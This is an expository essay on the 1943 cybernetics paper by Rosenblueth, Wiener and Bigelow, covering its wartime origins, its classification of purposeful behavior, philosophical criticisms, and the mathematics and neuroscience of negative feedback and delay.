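# Purpose as Negative Feedback: The 1943 Account of Goal-Directed Behavior by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, Its Critics and Its Successors

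## What problem was the 1943 paper meant to solve?

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology," a seven-page paper, appeared in the journal *Philosophy of Science* in 1943. Its authors were Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School; Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Julian Bigelow, an engineer working with Wiener on a war project. They argued that scientists can study goal-seeking by observing behavior from outside, and that one description fits both animals and some machines. The mechanism they had in mind was negative feedback, in which a system senses how far it is from a goal and uses that difference to get closer. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

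The problem is much older than the 1943 paper. Teleology means explaining a thing or event by the goal it serves. Aristotle counted this goal among the four causes of a thing, along with its matter, its form and whatever started the change, and later writers called it the final cause. One of his examples is a man who takes a walk for the sake of his health. Any health he gains comes after the walk, and we normally expect a cause to come before its effect, so it is hard to see how health could be the cause, even though the explanation sounds perfectly good. The man may also fall ill anyway, and then the health that was supposed to cause his walk never exists. Such difficulties helped discredit final causes in physics from the seventeenth century on.

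A man who walks for his health does so because he already wishes to be healthy, so the explanation does not require a future result to cause a present action. But explaining purpose this way always ties it to a state of mind, which is awkward for anyone who wants to say that a frog or a plant does something for the sake of an end. It became more awkward under behaviorism, the school of psychology associated with John B. Watson and later B. F. Skinner, which confined the science to what an observer can record. A strict behaviorist could report that a hungry rat runs through a maze, tries another alley when one is blocked, and stops at the food. Saying that the rat wanted the food was either shorthand for that pattern or a claim about something unobservable. Critics said behaviorism could not account for intention. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison 2003), the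 historian of science Peter Galison says Wiener accepted the ban on mental states and thought he could bring intention back in as a pattern of observable behavior.

### Perry's thermostat

In 1917, a generation before the 1943 paper, the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had looked for purpose among the observable facts. His *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* starts by rejecting the idea that purpose is ordinary causation read backward. The physics of his day seemed to suggest this idea, because a law of nature connects earlier and later states and can be used to work out the past from the future as well as the future from the past. Perry replied that a falling body's present speed depends on how long it has been falling, not on whether it will fall for another second. We can infer the past from the present only because the past determined the present.

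Perry was just as critical of the idea that a process has a purpose whenever it tends toward some end state. Cooling water tends to become ice, and a sliding body tends to come to rest. We notice these end states, but they play no special part in bringing the process about, and the water does not cool for the sake of freezing. Perry argued that an event happens for the sake of an outcome only if it happens because it leads to that outcome and would not have happened otherwise.

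When an outside disturbance pushes an organism away from its normal state, the organism often responds in a way that cancels the disturbance, as when a cough clears a particle from the throat. Perry called this compensatory adjustment. He did not count a candle flame that recovers its shape after a gust, because the flame does nothing to oppose the wind. He did count a house with a furnace and a thermostat, which opposes the cold, and a steam engine with a governor, which opposes a change of speed. He thought it didn't matter that people designed these devices, since such a mechanism might have arisen in nature. He extended the analysis to growth, where an organism works toward a state it has never had, and to a bird's autumn flight south, which as a whole offsets a winter the bird never experiences.

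Perry had considered the 1943 paper's thesis and declined it, so the philosopher Richard Taylor, the paper's best-known critic, was only half right to say that Perry had anticipated it. A thermostat responds to the temperature by a fixed rule. The rule keeps the house steadily warm, but the furnace lights because the room is cold, not because of that result. Perry allowed that one could sensibly call the set temperature "good" for the heating plant, but he preferred to keep the vocabulary of purpose for "plastic or modifiable adjustment", in which the outcome itself determines whether the behavior occurs. He left the details to a later article on docility, or teachability. The behaviorist Edward Tolman made docility a mark of purpose in animals in 1932. A reader in 1943 could therefore already have met both the thermostat example and a reason not to call a thermostat purposive.

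Perry did not have the engineers' general theory of such devices, which developed between the wars under the name of negative feedback. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the temperature of the room and compares it with the setting. If the room is at 18, the two-degree difference switches the furnace on, and the furnace runs until the difference is gone. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the furnace comes on again, though the thermostat has no information about windows. This is feedback because the result of the system's own action, a warmer room, comes back to it as an input. It is negative because the input works against the deviation; a thermostat wired the wrong way round would heat a warm room further. The governor does the same with moving parts. As Mindell (1996) describes it in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, two balls spin with the engine and swing outward as it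 speeds up, and a linkage then cuts the supply of steam. In both devices, every cause, including the setting, exists at the time it acts.

### Rosenblueth, Wiener and the anti-aircraft predictor

Rosenblueth came to feedback from physiology. He was a collaborator of Walter Cannon, who had coined the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady, for example by releasing stored sugar when the level in the blood falls. Cannon had described this self-regulation in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932). Rosenblueth also ran a monthly dinner at Harvard where young scientists, mostly from the medical school, read papers on scientific method and heard criticism that Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* as "good-natured but unsparing". Wiener met Rosenblueth there through a physicist colleague at MIT, and the two came to share a conviction that the best prospects in science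 lay in the neglected ground between established fields. They agreed on this long before the war gave them a joint subject.

In the autumn of 1940, while German bombers were attacking Britain, Wiener took up the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. Planes by then flew at a considerable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them, and a shell could take as long as 20 seconds to arrive, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be. Under a government contract of December 1940, Wiener and Bigelow set out to build a machine that would compute a plane's future position from its observed track.

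A pilot whom nobody is shooting at flies nearly straight, so his position can be predicted by extending his track in a straight line. After the first shell bursts, he swerves. If he could swerve entirely at will, little could be predicted, but Wiener saw several limits on him. Too sharp a turn would make him black out or would break up the plane. The controls affect the plane's position only after a delay, since they change its acceleration first, then its speed, then its position. And a frightened man in combat mostly does what his training taught him. Evasive flight therefore has regularities that a machine could use to predict it.

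The first design followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently when the track turned a corner. Refining it for smooth tracks made this worse. Wiener concluded that accuracy on smooth tracks and stability at corners had to be traded off against each other, and that the only sensible compromise was statistical, which meant choosing the predictor with the smallest average squared error over the kinds of flights one expects. To get data, he and Bigelow built a stand-in for the cockpit, in which a volunteer turned a crank to chase a spot of light across the ceiling with a second spot. The crank moved the second spot indirectly, and its springs and weights made it feel wrong in the hand. Wiener reports in his autobiography, *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), that they fitted the predictor to one person at one stage of training. According to Galison, data from one pilot were of little use for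 predicting another.

The problem involved a pilot, who steered the target, and a gunner, who had to keep it in the sights until radar could take over the pointing. Wiener wanted one mathematical treatment of the whole system, which he wrote required putting its parts on "a single basis, either human or mechanical". Since engineers understood machines much better than psychologists understood gunners, he and Bigelow looked for a mechanical equivalent of both men. Pilot and gunner both seemed to watch their own errors and act to reduce them. Engineers already knew this method of control from servomechanisms, machines that steer themselves by negative feedback, such as a gun turret that turns until it points in the direction the computer has calculated.

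If people worked this way, they should also break down the way feedback machines do. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether they did, and he immediately named a tremor, often linked to damage in the cerebellum, that fitted their description. Wiener took this as strong confirmation, and the three wrote their paper.

The predictor had little practical success. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who supervised the project, tried the machine at a demonstration in July 1942 and said it gave him "the feeling of having my mind read". Warren Weaver, who ran the government's fire-control research, wondered whether it was a useful miracle or a useless one. It could predict only a second or two ahead. On recorded flights it did barely better than a far simpler design from Bell Laboratories, and the contract ended in January 1943.

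### What historians make of the wartime origin

Historians agree that the predictor set Wiener thinking about purpose, but they disagree about how much of the idea came from it. Andrew Pickering makes a modest claim for its influence. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, he notes that engineers were already familiar with feedback devices, and that the founding step was to generalize the picture as far as possible, across machines, animals and human beings. This is close to Wiener's own account but gives Rosenblueth more of the credit. It also mainly concerns the American founders. According to the review *Cybernetics in Action*, Pickering's book on the British cyberneticians puts the science of the brain at the center instead of mathematics and engineering.

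Galison goes further, arguing that the original model was the enemy pilot, hidden in his plane and known only through its movements. Wiener then applied the model to the Allied gunner, and finally to human beings in general. The facts about the machine and the people who tested it are well documented. The thesis that cybernetics still carries the meaning it had in its wartime origins is interpretation, and Galison presents it as his own argument in passages of his 1994 essay that a reader copied out on the annotation site Hypothesis (2022). In the interview he adds that a historian should never say things could not have happened otherwise.

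Archival evidence casts doubt on the order of steps in Wiener's story. David Mindell, a historian of technology, found a memorandum of May 1941 in which the engineer Harold Hazen urged research on "the human being as a servo", by which he meant the operator on his own side. Hazen had just visited the American army's anti-aircraft facilities. A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories described the eye, brain and muscles of a man tracking a target as links in a negative feedback loop. Wiener's own first mention of the operator as a feedback element, so far as Mindell can tell, dates from the spring of 1942. Mindell concludes that Wiener gave eloquent form to an idea already spreading among engineers. The dates are well established, but that Wiener picked the idea up from these colleagues is Mindell's inference, though a likely one. In any case, engineers could see the gunner as a servomechanism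 without first considering the enemy.

The two also disagree about Wiener's background. Galison says he carried over methods from earlier studies of feedback devices, whereas Mindell holds that his prewar work on electrical networks did not deal with feedback. The best evidence is Wiener's own account, which supports Mindell. He later admitted that he and his collaborator had lacked a thorough understanding of how to feed a machine's output back into it.

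### A program for experiments

According to Wiener, he and Rosenblueth saw the seven-page paper as "a statement of program for a large body of experimental work" on the nervous system. Physiologists of the time tended to treat the brain and spinal cord as a self-contained organ that receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles. Wiener and Rosenblueth wanted them to study loops in which activity leaves the nervous system through the muscles, changes something, and comes back in through the sense organs. The two men hoped to found an institute where scientists from several fields would work as equals, with this research as its central topic.

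Rosenblueth presented the idea in New York in 1942, before the paper was published, at a meeting on the nervous system that the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored. Warren McCulloch, who studied the organization of the brain at the University of Illinois, was in the audience. In the winter of 1943–44 Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton, where each group found that it could already use the others' ideas and that they needed a common vocabulary. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked Wiener whether other mental capacities could be explained in the same way. Wiener told him to send a list, and Boring sent one with fourteen capacities.

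The field had no name until the summer of 1947, when Wiener's group chose "cybernetics", from the Greek word for steersman. The name was partly in honor of an 1868 article on governors by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Perry had examined the governor thirty years before the group chose the name, and had judged that it did not qualify as purposeful.

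## What does the paper say purpose is?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and teleological if it is also controlled by negative feedback. They first settle how to study an object, then reach both definitions by dividing the behavior of animals and machines into narrower and narrower classes.

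### Studying an object from outside

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow start from any object that can be considered separately from its surroundings. Its output is any change it produces in those surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes the object. A scientist using what they call the behavioristic method studies the output and its relation to the input, and leaves out how the object works inside. A scientist using the functional method studies the internal organization and treats the object's dealings with its surroundings as incidental. For a heating system, the behavioristic method would produce a record of room temperatures and of when the furnace ran, while the functional method would produce a wiring diagram.

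Wiener later used the term "black box" for an apparatus known only from the outside. According to a definition quoted in Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, a black box performs a definite operation on its present and past input, but we need not know anything about the structure that performs it.

This method suits a comparison of animals with machines because very different insides can produce the same behavior. Nahas (2025) points out in *Organisms as Agents* that Rosenblueth and Wiener stated this principle outright in 1945. In 1950 they illustrated it with a car that follows a man down a road in order to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. Gary Cziko opens his chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* with this passage.

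The paper defines behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, remarked in a footnote that a perfectly still object "behaves" on this definition as long as other things move around it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew the term was too broad to be useful by itself, and they relied on adjectives to narrow it. Wiener thought that psychologists had neglected this work of distinguishing kinds of behavior. In a 1942 letter to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, which Nahas quotes, he called behaviorism an established method but complained that "no behaviorist has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior".

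### The classification

At each step the authors split a class in two, leave one half alone and split the other half again.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active: a homing torpedo | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| May an observer interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a homing torpedo | Purposeless, or random: a roulette wheel, a clock, a gun |
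| Do signals from the goal change the behavior while it is going on? | Teleological: a machine that steers by the light of its target | Non-teleological: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object act on where its target is going to be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba, a bloodhound |

Active and passive behavior differ in where the energy for the output comes from. An active object may have taken in its energy long before, as a clock does when someone winds it, but the immediate input does not power the output. A thrown object is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. The authors also count a soaring bird as passive, because it only controls energy that stays outside it.

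In the 1943 classification, only active behavior can be purposeful. Soaring counts as passive, so a bird that soared straight to its nest would not be behaving purposefully, however obvious its destination. That is hard to accept, and in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that passive behavior, such as the movement of a compass needle, can also be purposeful.

The paper's most philosophically important distinction is between purposeful and purposeless behavior. Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, this condition would be contact with a ship. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the view that all machines are purposeful, with three counterexamples. People design roulette wheels to produce results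 with no direction. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move toward a final condition. A person may use a gun for a purpose but may also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to the gun's performance. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful".

"Random" is an odd label for a class that contains clocks. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature and leaves "an amorphous remainder", so the things in the remainder need not have anything in common.

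The paper then divides purposeful behavior by whether it involves feedback, a word that engineers of the time used in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns as input. The paper's example is an electrical amplifier, and it treats the returning energy as having the same sign as the original signal and so adding to it. The paper adopts the narrower sense, negative feedback, in which an object's error relative to a fairly specific goal controls its behavior, as in a thermostat.

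The amplifier was a poor example of positive feedback. Cziko recounts that in 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories worked out how to build telephone amplifiers with far more amplification than they needed and give up most of it through negative feedback, so that the remaining amplification hardly changed as the vacuum tubes aged. Negative feedback was therefore already used in machines that had no target to hit.

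In purposeful behavior without feedback, no signal from the goal changes the activity once it has begun. Examples include a machine set to strike a luminous object although the machine cannot sense light, a snake striking at a frog, and a frog striking at a fly. The authors infer from the speed of the strike that these animals use no feedback. Nerve impulses would hardly have time to travel from the retina to the central nervous system and set off further impulses to the muscles before the movement was over.

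This argument relies on the animal's internal physiology, which the behavioristic method was supposed to leave out. An experimenter who kept to the method could jerk the fly aside just after the strike began and see whether the frog's tongue followed it. Nahas holds that the paper defines feedback purely by external inputs and outputs. Such an experiment shows how that definition could be applied, even though the paper itself argues from physiology.

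With feedback, the object keeps receiving signals and correcting itself. A machine could follow a moving light by responding to the light's direction and intensity. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow consider this more effective than a single strike without feedback, especially when the goal moves. However, badly damped feedback can make the machine swing more and more widely until it misses.

The authors further divide teleological behavior into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and the authors knew of no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. Prediction requires an animal or machine to distinguish at least a position and a time. In the authors' view, a bloodhound on a trail makes no predictions, because smell indicates only distance, through its intensity. Hearing and especially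 sight locate things more accurately and so allow better prediction. A machine that is to intercept a moving light needs a photoelectric cell to detect the light and an internal organization that can interpret the cell's signals.

The order of a prediction depends on how many paths the object must foresee. A cat chasing a mouse needs to foresee only the mouse's path, so its prediction is first-order. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow and arrow takes a still higher order. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought it likely that a rat or a dog cannot manage third- or fourth-order predictions, and that human beings may be capable of quite high orders. They suggested that this may be part of the gap between people and other mammals, but cited no experiments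 to support the idea.

The stone-throwing example clearly recalls the anti-aircraft work, since a gunner firing at a plane faces the same problem at greater speed. But the example fits badly into the paper's classification, which places orders of prediction under behavior with feedback. The thrower cannot correct the stone after releasing it, just as the snake cannot correct its strike. At most, there is feedback while the thrower takes aim.

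### What the classification is for

The authors do not present these classes as the natural kinds of behavior. One could equally divide behavior into linear, where output is proportional to input, and non-linear, or into continuous and discontinuous. *What Is/Was Cybernetics?*, an essay on the paper, emphasizes this candor and treats the scheme as a set of divisions chosen to reach a particular endpoint. The authors would not have disagreed. They say they adopted the scheme because it singles out prediction, which suggests increasingly complex tests of what an organism can do, because it draws attention back to purpose, and because it applies equally to machines and living things.

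Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow say that the broad classes of behavior are the same in machines and organisms, but that narrower ones may occur in only one of the two. For example, no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolls on wheels.

Functional study reveals much deeper differences between organisms and machines. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other large, complex molecules, whereas machines are mostly metal. A television receiver builds up its picture by scanning, at about 20 million signals per second by the authors' estimate. The fastest nerve fibers carry only about a thousand impulses per second, so the eye instead uses about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods in parallel. Future engineers might build a robot that resembled a mammal in structure as well as in behavior, though the authors observe that the best model of a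 cat would be another cat.

Scientists at the time used similar methods to study organisms and machines. According to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, whether they always should depends on whether one group has a qualitatively unique characteristic that the other lacks. The three write that none had appeared "so far". The paper therefore doesn't prove that organisms and machines are alike in every respect that matters to purpose. It describes both in the same terms and leaves open that someone might find a difference.

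### An interpretation and a mechanism

"Teleological" behavior is a subclass of "purposeful" behavior, but the two terms are defined by different kinds of criteria. Behavior is purposeful if someone may interpret it as directed toward a goal, and the authors do not say who the interpreter is or what evidence would make an interpretation wrong. Whether it is also teleological depends on how the object works, which an experiment can test. If an experimenter blocks the signal from the target and the torpedo keeps correcting its course as before, that signal was not controlling it.

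This second definition makes "teleological behavior" synonymous with behavior controlled by negative feedback, and the authors say the term gains from having so restricted a meaning. The definition is more precise, but it still depends on the kind of interpretation that made "purposeful" vague. The authors define the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone has to decide what the final state is before there is an error to measure. This hardly matters for a torpedo, because its designers can tell us what it is supposed to hit, but an amoeba has no designers to ask.

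The meaning of "goal" also changes. In the definition of purpose, it means a final condition. A page later, the goal gives off light, moves and sends signals. A ship can do these things, but the condition of having hit the ship cannot. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow can speak of signals from the goal only because all their examples of feedback include an object, such as a mouse or a light, that sends them.

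### Strains within the text

The authors concede that "may be interpreted" sounds too vague to be useful, but reply that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact" and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects a purpose, and the movements follow automatically. The person does not order particular muscles to contract in a particular sequence. The authors think this explains why physiologists had failed to account for voluntary action. An experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain sets off the pathways to the muscles, but not a purpose.

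Barely a page later, they call the definition of purposeful behavior "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". A term has operational meaning when some procedure can settle whether it applies. It is strange to call purpose a physiological fact in one's own case while saying that no procedure can reliably detect it in general. The two claims are compatible if physiology settles the matter for voluntary acts and the definition is vague only for everything else. But then the case for a concept meant to cover torpedoes rests on people's awareness of acting voluntarily, which an outside observer cannot record.

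*Gaian Systems* makes a similar criticism. To identify purpose, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow have to move from observing behavior to explaining it by what happens inside. This seems right, and it weakens their claim to have found purpose by the behavioristic method alone. In the example of the glass of water, feedback can account for how the hand brings the glass to the mouth, but not for how the person came to choose drinking. *What Is/Was Cybernetics?* describes this as equating seeking goals with setting them.

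The paper contradicts itself more flatly about feedback. The authors write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but in the same paragraph they define a kind of purposeful behavior that has no feedback. Nahas suggests that they use "feedback" in two ways. A signal from the goal sets off every purposeful act, but such signals go on adjusting the act only in teleological behavior. The text partly supports this reading, since the authors say that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. However, a signal that only starts a movement does not correct an error, so it is not negative feedback in the sense they adopted a paragraph earlier.

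Nahas's suggestion also fails to cover the machine that someone has set to strike a luminous object it cannot sense. Like a gun pointed at a target, that machine never receives a signal from its goal, yet the authors count the machine as purposeful and the gun as purposeless. They exclude the gun because a person can fire it at random, but a person could also set the machine at random. The only apparent way to be consistent is to attribute the purpose in both cases to the person who did the aiming.

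The examples of purposeless machines have a related weakness. The definition refers to what an object does, but the authors justify their exclusions partly by how the machines are designed and used. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990) objects that they confuse the purpose a designer has for a machine with the purpose an observer describes in its behavior. He points out that a roulette wheel has a definite function, to produce random numbers, and that a casino would consider it a costly failure if it did not.

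The objection succeeds against the authors' treatment of the roulette wheel, because they appeal directly to what the wheel was designed for. It is less fair to their treatment of the clock. They grant that the clock's designer has a purpose and deny only that the clock's performance is directed to a final condition, which is the distinction von Glasersfeld wants. They may not apply it correctly, though, since a clock stays in step with the time of day, which looks like a definite correlation in time, and it eventually stops if nobody winds it.

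Unlike all these cases, the torpedo senses its target and corrects its course. The authors call it "intrinsically purposeful" without defining "intrinsic", and feedback is the only feature they mention that could explain the word. The looser definition therefore seems redundant for machines, since a machine counts as clearly purposeful when it has the feedback that would also make it teleological. This may be why the authors felt able to write that all purposeful behavior requires feedback.

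### Dropping the future cause

The authors argue that teleology was discredited chiefly by the idea that a cause can come later than its effect. They say that in rejecting this idea, scientists also gave up the study of purpose, which is necessary for understanding some kinds of behavior. The authors propose to revive the study of purpose without assuming that causes can follow their effects.

Like the thermostat, a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship needs no future cause. The angle between its heading and the direction of the sound determines how far the rudder turns. The collision comes later, if at all, and plays no part in the steering. Cziko sums up the paper's view as present causes that have present effects but act in a circle. Von Glasersfeld also finds no future cause in feedback, but for a reason not found in the 1943 paper. He places the goal inside the mechanism, as a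 stored standard with which it compares what it senses.

The authors' own explanation is more sweeping and harder to follow. They write that purposefulness, as they define it, is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and that teleology shares only a time axis with causality. They describe causality as a one-way and relatively irreversible "functional relationship", whereas teleology concerns behavior.

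Nahas finds these remarks odd and considers several readings. The authors may have meant to contrast one-way causes with the circular causes in a feedback loop, but they make the claim about purposeful behavior in general, which need not involve a loop. Or they may have meant that purpose is only a useful description and explains nothing. Nahas prefers a reading on which "cause" belongs to the functional method and "purpose" to the behavioristic one. Asking how a future goal causes a present movement would then mix up two ways of studying an object.

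This last reading fits the paper's closing sentence best, and it works for the bare notion of purposeful behavior. Calling behavior purposeful describes how it looks, without saying what causes it, past or future. The reading does not work for teleological behavior. The authors use causal terms when they describe signals that "direct", "modify" and "guide" the object and an error that controls it. Blocking the signal to see whether the torpedo still turns is a test of cause and effect. Teleological behavior does have causes, but they are all in the present, so it needs no future cause.

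The authors are more convincing about determinism, the view that earlier states fix later ones. They treat the opposite of teleology as non-teleology, whereas their predecessors had opposed teleology to determinism, as if an event with a purpose had to escape the influence of the past. A clock and a homing torpedo can both be deterministic, although only the torpedo is teleological. The authors limit this claim to behavior in "the realm where determinism applies", presumably with quantum physics in mind.

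## How does negative feedback produce goal-seeking, and when does it fail?

A homing torpedo keeps turning to reduce its current error. Simple arithmetic shows why this rule brings a machine to its goal, and why it can also drive the machine away.

Suppose a pursuer moves along a line toward a fixed target. At each step it senses its distance from the target and moves so as to remove a fraction k of that distance. The error that remains is

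next error = (1 − k) × present error.

Suppose each move is k times the pursuer's current error, its distance from the target. With k = 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. The pursuer closes in from any starting distance, and if someone pushes it back along the way, it starts closing in again. With k = 1.5, it overshoots each time but still closes in, and the errors run −4, 2, −1, where a minus sign means that the pursuer is past the target. When k is above 2, each move is still toward the target but is so large that it leaves the pursuer further away than before. With k = 2.5, for example, the errors run −12, 18, −27.

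Suppose a pursuer repeatedly measures its distance from the target and tries to move k times that distance toward it. Any k between 0 and 2 will get it there, and the exact value affects only how quickly. This tolerance is much of the practical appeal of feedback. A pursuer that measured the distance only once, and whose motor delivered three quarters of the intended move, would stop 2 units short of a target 8 units away. With feedback, the same weak motor reduces a k of 0.5 to 0.375, and the pursuer arrives a little later. Wiener makes the same point about steering ships. When friction holds back the tiller, the steering engine takes in more steam, which pushes the tiller harder toward the position set by the wheel.

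### Acting on old information

Sensing takes time. Suppose the pursuer's information is one step old, so that it removes a fraction of the previous error:

next error = present error − k × previous error.

With k = 1.5 again, suppose the pursuer stands still at a distance of 8 before it starts, so that the present and previous errors are both 8. The errors then run −4, −16, −10, 14, 29. The delay first causes trouble on the second move, when the pursuer is already 4 past the target but still acts on the earlier error of 8, so it moves another 12 in the wrong direction. With this delay, the rule is stable only when k is below 1.

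| Strength of correction | Age of the information | Successive errors |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | current | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| k = 1.5 | current | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| k = 2.5 | current | 8, −12, 18, −27 |
| k = 1.5 | one step old | 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29 |
| k = 0.5 | one step old | 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0 |

Wiener also finds a limit of 1 on the strength of the feedback in a simpler loop whose only imperfection is a fixed delay. Any deviation comes back after the delay, reversed in sign and multiplied by the strength of the feedback. If the strength is greater than 1, the deviation grows on every trip around the loop.

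A delay in correcting an error does harm at particular frequencies. If the error swings slowly from side to side, a slightly late correction still opposes it. If the error swings fast enough to change sides during the delay, the correction pushes it further out. If it completes a whole cycle during the delay, the correction opposes it again. The feedback can therefore reinforce an error even when the machine is wired correctly. Rosenblueth and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that badly damped feedback becomes positive instead of negative "for certain frequencies of oscillation".

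The effect shows up in healthy people. In *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* (Susilaradeya, Xu and colleagues, 2019), eight volunteers pressed with their index fingers to keep a cursor on a target that moved slowly and smoothly around a circle. The cursor sped up and slowed down about twice a second, although the target did not. Delaying the cursor by 100 milliseconds slowed this fluctuation to about 1.4 times a second, and delaying it by 200 milliseconds slowed it to about once a second.

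They then shook the cursor. With no added delay, the volunteers' corrections enlarged a shake of two cycles per second. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, the corrections reduced that shake but enlarged shakes of one and three cycles per second. A loop with a built-in delay of about 300 milliseconds would behave roughly this way. The experiment is good evidence for the theory because the added delay shifted the problem to the frequencies the theory predicts and improved control at one frequency.

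The simplest cure is a gentler correction, as the last row of the table shows. William Powers, a control theorist who held that behavior serves to control what an organism perceives, thought that psychologists had made far too much of delay. In *Objections to PCT Answered* (Cziko and Powers 1992), a mailing-list exchange, he writes that suitable filtering can stabilize a loop with a lag, and that the fastest loops through the spinal cord take only 9 or 10 milliseconds, compared with about 200 for a reaction to a sudden sight. He is right that delay alone does not rule out feedback control. But movements guided by sight depend on the slower loop, and a gentler correction follows a moving target less closely.

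Some feedback loops fail however strong or weak the feedback is. Wiener describes a ship that steers itself by a gyrocompass, with an engine that turns the rudder at a speed proportional to the ship's deviation from its course. The rudder keeps turning in the same direction until the ship is back on course, so its angle is greatest at that moment and the ship swings past. Engineers fix this with a second feedback loop, which keeps the rudder's angle, instead of its speed, proportional to the deviation.

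### Moving targets and prediction

If the target moves away by a distance v at every step, the pursuer falls behind until its correction per step equals v, and then stays v/k behind. With v = 3 and k = 0.5 it trails by 6, because at that distance it moves 3 per step, as fast as the target. A larger k shortens the lag, but k must stay below 1 because of the one-step delay. A pursuer with that delay and no other help therefore always trails by more than the target moves in one step.

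Extrapolation removes the lag. If the pursuer estimates the target's velocity v from two earlier positions and adds it to each of its own moves, the target's motion cancels out, and the errors shrink as though the target were standing still. When the target turns, the estimate is wrong for a while, which causes a new kind of error, as happened with Wiener's first anti-aircraft predictor at corners. Removing the lag is an advantage that helps explain why the 1943 classification singles out prediction. Wiener later called such control anticipatory feedback and illustrated it with duck shooting.

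A pursuer can also predict the effect of its own moves. Suppose its information is one step old, but it keeps a record of its last move. Subtracting that move from the old error gives the present error, and with k = 1.5 the errors run −4, 2, −1 again, as if there were no delay. Control engineers call this kind of controller a Smith predictor. It needs an accurate model of what its commands do, since a pursuer that is wrong about its last move will also be wrong about where it is now.

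### The patient and the glass of water

The 1943 paper contains one conjecture that an experimenter could test, and it came from the mathematics of how feedback fails. Wiener and Bigelow already knew of a disorder in which feedback is missing. Patients with tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis, lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and cannot pick up a pencil without watching what they are doing. The theory implied that too much feedback should be just as disabling, so Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether such a disorder existed. He named purpose tremor, which results from damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and it fitted the prediction.

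Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient who shows no obvious disorder at rest. When he carries a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth, more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. This seemed to them so similar to a machine with undamped feedback that they suggested the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms involved in purposeful movement. The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that the patient minds failing and the machine does not, but their suggestion concerns only the movement.

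Wiener contrasted purpose tremor with the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which typically appears at rest and often eases when the patient moves deliberately. He believed parkinsonian tremor comes from the loops that maintain posture, and purpose tremor from the loop that guides voluntary acts. This makes the analogy more specific, since the feedback that compares the hand with the glass operates only while the person is reaching for it.

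An analogy of this kind cannot identify the fault, however. In the pursuer's arithmetic, oscillations grow when the correction is too strong, but also when a moderate correction relies on old information. Wiener spoke of "excessive feedback" and guessed that the cerebellum sets the proportion between the signals from the limbs and the strength of the muscles' response. The tremor would then occur because k is too large. Delay could explain it equally well, because delays in the nervous system are long. The review *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* (2009) gives a range of about 50 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the sense and the situation.

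### Is the correction too strong or too late?

Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, came close to testing these two possibilities against each other. Eleven patients with cerebellar damage and eleven healthy people of similar age followed a moving target with a cursor, which they controlled by bending and straightening an elbow they could not see. The target's motion combined 15 rhythms, so nobody could anticipate it. In some trials the experimenters secretly made the cursor move 35 percent more or 35 percent less than the arm. People who use visual feedback should adjust the size of their movements to compensate. Both groups compensated partially, and to about the same extent.

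The patients' movements lagged further behind the target than those of healthy people, especially in its faster rhythms. Zimmet and colleagues fitted a large family of feedback models to the data. The four best models gave patients and healthy people the same strength of correction. In these models, the delay before information about a person's own movement affected the next correction was between 141 and 183 milliseconds in the patients and zero in the healthy group.

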